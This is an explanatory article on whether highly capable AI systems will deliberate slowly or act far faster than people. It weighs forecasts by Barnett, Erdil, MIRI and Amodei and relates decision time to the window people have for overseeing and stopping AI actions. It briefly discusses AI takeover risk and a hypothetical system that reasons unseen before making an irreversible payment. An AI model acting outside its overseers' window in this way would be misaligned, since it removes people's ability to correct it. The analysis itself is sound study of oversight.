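# Will the most capable AI systems decide slowly, and what would that mean for human oversight?

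## What it means for an AI system to decide slowly

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer hard questions better when they spend longer on them. Since OpenAI released a model called o1 in late 2024, developers have built products in which the model works through a problem in writing, sometimes for minutes or hours, before it answers. Some forecasters infer that the most capable AI systems will spend a long time on important decisions. Others expect those systems to think and act far faster than any person. This matters for human oversight because people who supervise an AI system need time to notice a bad decision and stop it. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "slow" to mean several different things.

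### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, one after another.

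Most leading models now write a good deal of text before they answer. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, usually called a chain of thought, in which it works through the task step by step. Developers get models to write this trace by training them on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarding correct results. Raschka recounts that the reward for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did not depend on the trace, and the model still learned to explain, backtrack and correct its own mistakes. The model takes longer to answer because it has to generate this extra text.

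Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to perform a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. (Many papers call it "test-time compute".) The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a bigger model uses more compute on every question, whereas a developer can use, say, 1,000 times more inference-time compute on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. The same system can therefore answer one question quickly and the next very slowly.

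Extra compute does not always mean extra time, though. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of the field, separates sequential methods, in which the model works through a problem step by step, from parallel ones, in which it produces many independent answers at once and a selection rule picks among them. Hybrid methods do both. Sequential methods take longer to produce an answer, while parallel sampling mostly adds to the cost of computing.

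Running attempts in parallel helps much less when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 20%, twenty attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, which then has to be recognised. If *p* is one in ten thousand, it takes nearly 7,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about real models: once the easy problems run out, each further problem solved by parallel sampling often needs exponentially more compute, and progress then depends on putting more work into individual answers. How much that extra work helps has to be measured, and the results vary a lot by task.

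### Decision time, serial speed and throughput

Decision time is the clock time from receiving a problem to committing to an answer or action. A simple identity breaks it into parts:

*T* = *N* × *t* + *W*

Here *N* is the number of steps the system takes one after another, *t* is the time each step takes, and *W* is the time it spends waiting for tools, experiments and people. Serial speed is 1/*t*, the number of dependent steps per second. For a language model, that usually means tokens per second in a single stream.

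In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an AI agent to repair a fault in a payments program. The model writes 30,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes five minutes. It also runs the program's tests ten times at 30 seconds each, which takes another five minutes. A colleague then approves the change 20 minutes later, so the total decision time is 30 minutes. Dropping the approval would save 20 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes from using chips twice as fast.

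In practice, waiting can take far longer than all the other parts of a decision. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tests each new model with about 1,000 runs. In theory these finish in about a day, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and human reviewers have to check suspicious runs.

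*N* counts only the longest chain of steps the system takes in order. If two copies of a model work side by side for 10,000 tokens each, *N* is 10,000, not 20,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses this kind of parallel work in its "Ultra" mode, which, by Raschka's account, takes about as much effort as the mode below it but speeds up the work with four subagents. In the payments example, if four fifths of the 30,000 tokens could be split equally among four subagents, the longest chain would fall to 12,000 tokens and the writing time from five minutes to two. Adding more subagents would not shorten the remaining fifth, which has to be done in sequence. Serial depth is the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last, and it sets a minimum for *N*. That minimum is provably high for some problems and close to zero for others.

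Steps are also not always visible as text. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Tillman (2026) lists three things a model can learn to use more of: tokens in its chain of thought, agents working together, and loops, in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times. OpenAI's Astra model uses a looping technique called "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Loops run in order and take time, so counting only visible tokens understates such a model's sequential work. One can count the loops in *N* or let them lengthen *t*, but not both.

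A decision could take minutes or months, depending on how long the model reasons. Tillman imagines a model trained with chains of thought of at most 100,000 tokens and asks whether chains of a million or a billion tokens would still improve its answers. At 100 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 17 minutes and a million take under three hours. A billion tokens in one stream would take almost four months.

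Throughput is the total work done per second across all copies and streams. Sixty-four copies writing 100 tokens per second each have a combined throughput of 6,400 tokens per second, but none of them reaches its own answer any sooner. Ord observes that if developers scale up inference-time compute a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies of a model, and adds that one could equally think of the systems as running a hundred times slower. The two descriptions are equivalent for the total work done per day, which is what Ord is estimating, but not for decision time. A hundredfold increase used for one long chain of reasoning makes each decision take a hundred times as long, while the same increase used for a hundred parallel attempts leaves the wait roughly unchanged.

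### Slower than what?

Someone who calls an AI system slow may be comparing it with a person doing the same task, a weaker AI, or the same system at a faster setting.

Current AI systems are mostly fast compared with people. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully, partly because they write code more quickly and partly because they take fewer actions, since they often get a program right in one go and have less to look up. Both *t* and *N* are therefore smaller. The comparison leaves out the tasks that agents fail, which may well be those that needed more time. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI systems run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and warns that systems which reach high intelligence through inference scaling "may be slower than humans". A chain of thought a hundred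 times longer would slow a system running at 100 times human speed to human speed, and one running at 10 times human speed to a tenth of human speed.

Whether a more capable AI decides more slowly than a weaker one depends on whether we compare answers of the same length or the same quality. Larger models usually take longer over each token, so the stronger system tends to finish later if both write answers of the same length. But a weaker model may need many rounds of revision to get the same answer right. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examines when a low-cost model with extra computation can match a stronger model that answers once, at no greater cost. The study is about money, but the same tradeoff applies to time. Suppose a small model writes 200 tokens per second and needs ten rounds of 6,000 tokens, while a large one writes 50 per second and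 needs 5,000 tokens in all. The small model takes five minutes and the large one takes 100 seconds, a third of the time, even though it writes at a quarter of the speed.

Some AI products are now designed to let users choose how much a system reasons. Raschka reports that OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for reasoning effort. At a high setting, the system is deliberately slower than it would be at a low one.

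These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about a single piece of work. For example, a security audit might take a specialist 20 hours and a strong model two hours at its highest setting. At its lowest setting, the same model would finish in ten minutes but miss more. An older, weaker model would produce a poor audit in five minutes. The strong model's two-hour run is ten times faster than the specialist, twelve times slower than its own run at the lowest setting, and 24 times slower than the older model, so one forecaster could correctly call it slow and another fast. For an overseer who needs an hour to follow the audit, the two-hour duration matters more than any of these ratios.

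### What METR's time horizons measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's widely quoted 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model takes to decide, although it sounds as if it does.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task for a human. If *h* is that length, *H* the time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls off, the curve has the form

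P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*b*)

which equals one half when *h* = *H*. The AI's own running time appears nowhere in it.

The original paper put the 50% time horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described public models' abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

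A horizon of ten hours refers to tasks that take people about ten hours, not to how long a model deliberates or can run unattended. If agents are five times faster than people on such a task, which is only a guess at what "several times" means, the model would need about two hours. METR does not report exact running times because they vary so much with the hosting company and the agent's setup.

The horizon does bear indirectly on speed. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults. Longer horizons therefore suggest that models can now complete longer chains of dependent work, though they don't show how fast the models do it.

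The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that they are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

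### Oversight, and the two forecasts

Oversight here means people's ability, with whatever tools they use, to see what an AI system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The time they have is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign an overseer could notice until nobody can prevent or undo the effect. This window can be much shorter or much longer than the decision time. A system might work for three hours with no one able to see its reasoning and then send an irreversible payment, which leaves a window of seconds. Another might decide in one second to order goods that ship on Thursday, and anyone can cancel the order until then.

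One forecast is that the most capable systems will decide slowly, because important problems benefit from long thought and systems that can use more thinking time well will take it. The rival forecast is that they will decide far faster than people, because machines take each step so quickly and more capable systems need fewer steps to solve a problem.

The two sides disagree most about *N* in the identity. They dispute whether a more able decider should stop sooner or go on longer, whether the behaviour of able people is any guide, how long extra thinking keeps improving the decision, and how much of the work has to happen in sequence. The disagreement about *t* is over whether gains in chip speed will outpace the growth of models and their chains of thought. Competition affects every term, since a company or an army with a faster rival may accept a worse decision to get it sooner. The colleague's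 approval, which took twenty of the thirty minutes in the payments example, is an obvious place to save time.

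## The case that the most capable systems will decide slowly

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, both formerly of the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2024 that very capable AI systems might not think much faster than people. Both were responding to people who assumed AI would be much faster.

Barnett's argument came out of a forum exchange about the risk of an AI takeover. He had put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%. A critic replied that 50 years was a strange unit to use, because if AI systems think far faster than people, 50 calendar years might hold as much history as several thousand past years. Barnett doubted that the systems would be that fast.

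### Barnett's argument

Barnett started from two models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced fewer tokens per second than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and people still preferred it in a large share of cases because its answers were better. He expected this to continue: as models became able to solve larger and more complex problems, customers would accept long delays to get those problems solved well. The argument can be set out like this:

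1. A system can think faster or think better, but beyond some point it can only gain one by giving up some of the other. (This is close to true by definition for a fixed set of chips. How steep the tradeoff is, is an empirical matter.)
2. On the most important decisions, extra thinking keeps improving the result for a long time. (Empirical.)
3. On those decisions, the people paying will value the improvement more than the time it costs them. (Empirical.)
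4. Developers will build what those people want. (Empirical, and probably the safest of the lot.)
5. The best balance between speed and quality lies fairly close to human speed. (Empirical, and the least certain.)

On the most complex tasks that delay important economic decisions, AI systems will end up within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed. On some highly important tasks, they may even be slower than people.

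Barnett's argument depends on the unstated claim that extra thinking keeps helping, since nobody would accept a delay that improved nothing. The critic disputed this, predicting that AI systems would soon be able to make fairly good judgements very quickly and, because further reasoning brings diminishing returns, would then make decisions much faster overall.

A small improvement to a decision is worth more when the stakes are higher. Suppose another day of analysis would raise a decision's expected value by 0.1%, and each day of delay costs $200,000. For a $1 billion factory, the extra day gains $1 million and is well worth the wait. For a $10 million warehouse with the same cost of delay, it gains only $10,000, far less than the delay costs. Barnett accepted that speed would matter more in many applications. Computers already do integer arithmetic far faster than people, and nobody wants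 them to slow down. His claim was about work such as running a company or managing construction.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that AI systems will decide more slowly than they could, not that they will decide at anything like human speed. A system able to run a million times faster than a person could give up 99% of that advantage for quality and still be ten thousand times faster. The link to human speed comes entirely from the last premise, and Barnett gave little support for it. He saw a "broad trend" towards human speeds in a single comparison, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he called his figure an "intuitive, random speculative guess".

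Barnett's forecast also covers a wide range, from a hundredth of human speed to a hundred times human speed. If a company's executives would spend 100 hours deciding on a merger, an AI system at the fast end would decide in one hour. A system at the slow end would need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed falls within this range. The forecast does rule out, at least for the most important work, a system that decides a thousand or a million times faster than a person.

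### Which way physical limits point

The critic thought the argument would fail once AI had transformed the economy. An economy that doubles every few weeks has to design and build physical things extremely fast, so the thinking behind them must be extremely fast too. The critic added that the speed of today's chips would be irrelevant by then, because only physical limits would matter.

Barnett replied that physical limits could favor either large, slow models or fast ones. People will put up with delay if physics allows models that are extremely useful because they are very large, and with some loss of quality if it allows models that are extremely useful because they are very fast. Chips are a long way from their limits, but that doesn't settle which of the two will happen, since a better chip can run the same model faster or a bigger model at the same speed.

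He qualified this prediction, saying he did not know enough about the physical constraints to forecast what would happen deep into such a transformation. He also granted that the right balance could conceivably still favour systems much faster than people. He was more confident about the period up to slightly after AI has automated most human labour.

### Erdil's version

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) reached a similar view from the hardware side, calculating that a typical large model on the chips of the time could write only about 50 tokens per second in a single stream. People often conclude that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than the brain because the clock in a leading AI chip ticks about a billion times per second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times per second. Erdil criticised this comparison because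 no useful computation finishes in one tick.

In the discussion under the post, Erdil added a more general claim: a system that does one narrow, simple task can do it at a very high serial speed, but serial speed tends to fall as developers make systems more general and give them harder tasks. Computers multiply 32-bit whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person can. By Erdil's estimate, though, a language model writes only about 20 words per second (or nearer 40, at three quarters of a word per token), compared with about one for a fast typist.

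Similarly, a program that picks tokens at random can produce them almost instantly, and a language model with fewer layers runs faster but writes worse text. Erdil argues that if a high rate of output were enough to show that GPT-4 thinks faster than a person, it would also show that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A calculator does finish sums sooner, but it can do almost none of what GPT-4 does, so ranking the two by speed of thought isn't useful.

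One commenter accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that the speeds of two systems can only be compared on tasks both can do, and most naturally on the hardest of those tasks. By that measure, a calculator is faster than GPT-4, and GPT-4 was already 10 to 100 times faster than people. An AI able to do research on its own should be compared with human researchers doing research. This seems the better way to measure speed, and it much weakens the calculator example, because what a calculator can't do has no bearing on how long an AI system takes to decide on a merger.

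But the same commenter conceded to Erdil that future systems could again become slower than people on hard enough problems, while staying faster on easy ones, if they have to search through many possibilities to reach high quality. Chess programs on ordinary computers were once in this position, and Erdil cited those of 1997 as an example.

### How the argument has held up

Barnett and Erdil both relied on the time a model takes per token, which is *t* in the identity for decision time. Since then, AI systems have become slower mainly because longer chains of thought have increased *N*. This supports the part of Barnett's argument about customers, since some choose to wait minutes or hours for a better answer. His evidence in 2024 was weaker, because people who preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 gave up only seconds.

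Even with this delay, AI systems are still usually "much faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, according to Kwa, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper. That is compatible with Barnett's range if "much faster" means less than a hundredfold. It is only mild evidence against the stronger suggestion that AI may be slower than people on important work, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear end point, where a system can stop once the program works. A chief executive choosing a strategy has no such test, and could keep looking for a better strategy indefinitely.

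### Does fast thinking speed up history?

The original dispute was about how much could go wrong in 50 years, which people had worried about before. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, argues that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they usually do in calendar time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human brains, in which a typical emulation might live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

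Barnett thought these arguments counted the wrong thing. He asked his critic to imagine a society with the same population as ours whose members think a hundred times faster than we do, but who each make only one decision every 100 years. Wars there would presumably be rarer than they are here, because for most of the time nobody would be deciding anything. What matters for the pace of events, on this view, is how often people or machines make good decisions:

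decisions per year = number of deciders ÷ average decision time in years

Faster thinking raises the rate of decisions only if it shortens the time each one takes. A system that used all its extra speed to think more about each decision would decide at the same rate. Erdil similarly preferred to measure total work rather than the speed of a single stream of thought. He uses an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, or about 8 × 10^24 for eight billion people. If all the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than that, he would accept that AI cognition had become faster than human cognition in an important sense, even if no single system was quick.

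Barnett noted that the total number of good decisions made per year has already risen enormously, mostly because there are more people. He cited from memory an analysis of a dataset of wars that found little sign that wars became more frequent as economies grew. If a higher rate of decisions did not bring more wars in the past, he saw no clear reason why it should in future. He called this evidence "highly tentative".

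The critic had two good replies. First, population growth adds very few deciders at the top, where governments choose between war and peace. A country of 100 million has one cabinet, just like a country of one million, and its meetings take about as long as meetings always have. The rate of major strategic decisions may therefore have risen or fallen only about threefold, and wars are too rare for anyone to detect an effect of that size. Second, the critic expected AI to raise rates of cognition roughly a thousandfold, far beyond anything in the historical record.

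The critic has the stronger argument here. Past growth changed the number of deciders, but governments still took about as long to decide, so we can't infer from the record of wars what would happen if that time fell by a factor of a thousand. Barnett's imagined society does show that fast thinking alone is not enough. But Barnett and the critic disagreed about whether AI systems would use their speed to decide sooner or to think for longer. The argument about wars works only if the case for slow decisions is already right, so it adds nothing to that case.

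Two commenters on Erdil's post disagreed about a related point. One argued that serial speed accelerates history, while total work does not straightforwardly do so. At 10 to 100 times human speed, this commenter wrote, "decades pass in a year". The other replied that physical processes would limit the pace, and gave an example in which AI engineers do a decade of engine design in a day and produce 1,000 candidate designs. Factories then need a month to make the engines and another month to test them, even if they handle all 1,000 at once. Ten rounds take about 20 months and replace a century of human work, a speed-up of about sixtyfold. Making the AI think a thousand times faster still would save at most the ten days of design. Decision time would then depend mainly on *W* rather than on *N* and *t*. The first commenter thought that good enough simulations could replace most of the tests,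 and the two did not settle the matter.

### Whether their views have changed

Neither Barnett nor Erdil seems to have withdrawn the argument. Barnett does not appear to have discussed decision speed in public since. Erdil has changed his mind about when powerful AI will arrive, but apparently not about how fast it will think. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu expected it in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's listing for their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and his median date for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

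That second conversation, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was mainly about timelines, a possible pause, and how AI systems would treat people. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research using a fixed pool of chips. He described this as using the same resources far more efficiently, which fits his 2024 expectation that any large speed advantage over people would come from throughput or better software rather than from quicker individual steps. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

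How fast forecasters expect AI to decide doesn't appear to depend on when they expect it to arrive. When Erdil and Barnett debated timelines on an Epoch AI podcast, Barnett expected AI to push annual US economic growth above 5% in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 or more. Yet both had argued that such systems might think at closer to human speed than most people assumed.

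## The case that they will decide far faster than people

Barnett and Erdil were answering people who believe that machines have an enormous speed advantage and will keep it. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, argues that once people automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it far better and faster than any person. AI systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do. MIRI sees no reason for this advantage to "suddenly go away" once AI can do everything the smartest people can.

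### Transistors and neurons

The best-known version of the argument starts from hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, set it out in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares then allow for the complexity of neurons by supposing that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike. With a billion operations per second, this gives

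10^9 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A machine of this kind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. A decision that takes an executive a 40-hour week would take the machine about 14 seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a claim about what physics permits, with today's transistors as a lower bound, not as a forecast of any product. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand additional sequential steps.

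Some readers of the book argued online that 1,000 operations was far too few. One critic thought the real number could be in the billions, because a neuron has roughly a thousand synapses, a chip needs at least one arithmetic operation for each, and each operation takes many transistors. But that figure counts all the operations, and speed depends only on those that must happen in order. Adding up 1,000 inputs takes 999 additions, yet a chip that adds them in pairs, with all the pairs at once, finishes in ten rounds. At about eight clock cycles per round, that is about 80 cycles, well within the allowance.

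A more serious problem is that nobody runs AI on a chip like this. AI chips have far fewer arithmetic circuits than a large model has connections, so they reuse the same circuits and spend much of their time moving data. Erdil had already pointed out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that Nvidia's A100 chip takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to do a matrix multiplication. That is more than 6,000 clock cycles, and a large language model does a couple of hundred such multiplications in a row for every token.

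In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that giving each connection in a model its own circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, if the model had 175 billion connections. The machine might run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that signals would take too long to cross such a large machine. A machine with 10^15 circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer thought designers could avoid this limit by dividing the work among thousands of chips. But he didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon earns more when many users share it at a lower speed.

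Defenders of the comparison also point to power density. By one rough estimate, a computer processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about a hundredth of a watt, so engineers can use much more energy for speed than evolution could. This persuaded at least one reader who had called the original argument invalid. Another objected that the brain is slow because, with only 20 watts, a large, slow memory gives more intelligence than a small, fast one. Companies face a milder version of the same choice because they pay for electricity.

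The comparison shows that biology sets no speed limit for machines. But we can infer little from it about decision time, because it covers only *t*, the time per step, and not *N*, the number of steps. The reader who started the online discussion defended the passage but conceded this point. He expected machines, much like people, to use quick pathways when speed matters and to use their extra speed for deeper thought when it doesn't.

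### Amodei's multiple of human speed

We can also compare people and machines by how fast they produce output. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) puts human conversation at 100 to 300 words per minute, or about ten bits of information per second, and gives a similar information rate for playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube. A language model writing 100 tokens per second produces about 4,500 words per minute, 15 to 45 times as fast as human conversation.

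This is close to the estimate by Dario Amodei that Ord cited. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and absorbs information and acts at "roughly 10–100x human speed". He adds that the physical world or other software may slow it down. Later he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, and then that they could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. These figures differ by a factor of ten or more, so they are best read as a rough indication.

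Amodei also expects such a system to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. If he means the time the system itself takes, then a system working for one week at 10 to 100 times human speed would do between ten weeks and two years of human work. So a system can think very fast and still take a week to decide.

Companies may be able to make each copy of an AI system faster by accepting less total work from their chips. One forecaster, after more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chips, guessed that human-level AI would run at about five times human speed, and would not have been surprised by anything from half to twenty times human speed. Those figures assume that the owner wants as much total work, or throughput, as possible from the chips. By the same estimate, cutting throughput by a factor of *k* would make each copy *k*² times faster, up to fairly large values of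 *k*. Cutting throughput to a fifth would then raise the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed.

This weakens Barnett's argument somewhat. He expected people to accept delay on some decisions, but those are also the decisions where a company can best afford to waste chips. It could therefore run the same long chain of reasoning and get the answer 25 times sooner.

### Ways to cut the delay

Amodei's multiple may be too low if engineers set out to reduce delay. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, starts from a demonstration in which specialised hardware from Cerebras ran a language model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern would not be surprised if the same task could take 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

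Some suggested methods reduce the number of steps. A model can reason in terser phrases, or use a larger vocabulary so that each token carries more information. Developers can also distil its reasoning by training it to reach in a few passes an answer that used to take a long chain of thought. The system can also run several short attempts in parallel, instead of one long one, and keep the best.

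Other methods make each step quicker. Engineers can reduce the number of operations in a network, run chips at higher clock speeds with more cooling, or build a chip with one model's weights fixed in its circuits. A system can also save time by planning for a user's most likely replies before the user answers.

Gwern offers the 10 milliseconds as a guess and doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly. Many of the speedups also depend on knowing the task in advance. Developers can distil reasoning about problems like those the model has already solved, and a hardwired chip can only run the model it was made for. Both help more with processing a million similar insurance claims than with deciding whether to merge two insurers, which will require much new reasoning.

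Gwern accepts that speed and intelligence can substitute for each other. In his example, a small, fast model that makes ten attempts and picks the best can match a model ten times its size. A developer with a very fast small model could therefore take the quick answer, or use the time saved to get a better one.

### "Fast once it works"

People who expect fast AI also argue from experience. One commenter on Erdil's post couldn't think of any task AI had learned that it didn't do far faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect machines to outpace people "not too long after" someone works out how to make them do the right computations. MIRI's example is Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But that example is about strength of play and doesn't show how long a weaker program would have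 needed to play as well.

Erdil replied that the pattern comes from how people choose their examples. We tend to say that AI can do a task only once it beats the best people under normal conditions, which include a time limit. Nobody described the Go programs of the early 2000s as superhuman but very slow, although they might have beaten the best players if given a vast amount of time per move.

Erdil's main example was chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were rated 2,400 to 2,500, some 300 to 400 points below Kasparov. With a lead that size, the stronger player usually takes 85% to 90% of the game points. According to Erdil, those programs could have matched the top players if given orders of magnitude more time to think than their opponents.

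Another commenter doubted even that, arguing that in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people gained more from the extra time than programs did because people spent it on the few promising lines of play. A home computer with 16 megabytes of memory might also have run out of space before more time could help. Erdil answered that giving both sides more time tests something else. A grandmaster who differed only in thinking ten times more slowly would also do badly in quick games and better in long ones.

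Erdil saw some truth in the weaker claim that the slow period is short, because the computation a program needs to match the best people falls so steeply that it soon goes from much slower than them to much faster. A third participant could find no real case in which machines had matched people slowly and then stayed slow for decades, but attributed this to how quickly chips improved for most of that history. If chips double in speed every two years, a program that is a thousand times too slow catches up in 20 years even if nobody improves it.

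The slow period still matters for forecasts about the most capable systems, because they work on problems that AI has only just become able to solve, and AI is most likely to be slow at those. If each new ability takes a few years to become fast, the newest abilities will always be fairly slow and the older ones very fast. An overseer would then have more time for a system's most novel decisions than for its routine ones, at least until progress became so quick that the slow period lasted only weeks.

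### What a fair comparison implies for research

One of Erdil's commenters proposed comparing speeds only on tasks that both AI and people can do. On that basis, the commenter expects that if a language model becomes able to do research on its own, with software around it that adds little delay, it will be 10 to 100 times faster than human researchers, because we already know how fast such models run. The commenter excludes systems that depend on extensive search.

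Reasoning models have made that exception more plausible. A later commenter still doubted that longer reasoning would cancel the speed advantage. A model that takes each step 300 times faster than a person would have to take 300 times as many steps to be as slow as a person. In this commenter's experience, people don't solve problems far beyond their ability by thinking about them a thousand times longer, so there may be little reason to have a machine try.

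Another participant illustrated this advantage with an AI that founds a company. It would look up corporate tax law, write a job advertisement, draw up a shortlist of offices and redesign its product after early feedback, each 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder. If it didn't know what to do next, it would work that out 10 to 100 times faster too. Anything that involved waiting for other people was the exception.

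Erdil said he would probably agree that for any task there will be some AI system that does it 10 to 100 times faster than people, provided there is no limit on how much computation it uses. He rejected only the argument that reaches this conclusion from clock speeds. So the two sides ended the exchange much closer than the book's figure of "10,000 times" would suggest.

### Would very fast growth require very fast decisions?

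Barnett's critic argued that an economy that doubles every few weeks must make its decisions extremely fast. How fast depends heavily on the growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses "explosive" for growth about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30% per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. Neither necessarily implies an economy that doubles every few weeks.

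Suppose a company now takes six months to decide on a new factory, and that every stage of economic life speeds up in proportion to growth:

| Growth of the economy | Doubling time | Time to decide on the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 3% per year, about today's rate | 23 years | 6 months |
| 30% per year | 2.6 years | 20 days |
| 100% per year | 1 year | 8 days |
| Doubling every four weeks | 4 weeks | 14 hours |

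The last row may not be physically possible soon. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth*, an essay arguing that such limits are looser than people think, notes that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that ran only on solar power, and used as much electricity per dollar of output as ours does, could not grow by more than 100% per year. Doubling every few weeks would take an energy source that generates the energy used to build it much sooner, or an economy that uses much less electricity per dollar of output.

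The proportional assumption also favors the critic. An economy can grow faster when more decisions happen at once, or when factories go up more quickly, without each decision getting shorter by the same factor. Even in the last row, a system writing 100 tokens per second could use about five million tokens to consider the factory before it had to decide.

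## What speed-accuracy theory predicts as ability rises

Whether a system would use five million tokens on a decision about a factory depends on how much the last million would improve the decision. Barnett assumed that extra thinking keeps improving important decisions, while his critic expected a more capable system to stop sooner. Since the 1940s, statisticians and psychologists have studied when to stop gathering evidence and decide. Their standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. It makes a fairly definite prediction about how ability affects decision time and a more complicated one about the effect of stakes.

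### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald at Columbia University and George Barnard in Britain independently worked out how to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Moehlis, Brown and colleagues write in *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks* that Alan Turing's group at Bletchley Park used the same method against the German navy's Enigma code.

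Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and we want to know which side. After each flip, we calculate how probable the results so far would be if the coin favoured heads, and divide by how probable they would be if it favoured tails. Each head multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. Wald's rule, the sequential probability ratio test, is to keep flipping until the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit chosen in advance. If we stop when one side leads by 12, the ratio is about 130 to 1 in its favour, and we name the wrong side 0.8% of the time.

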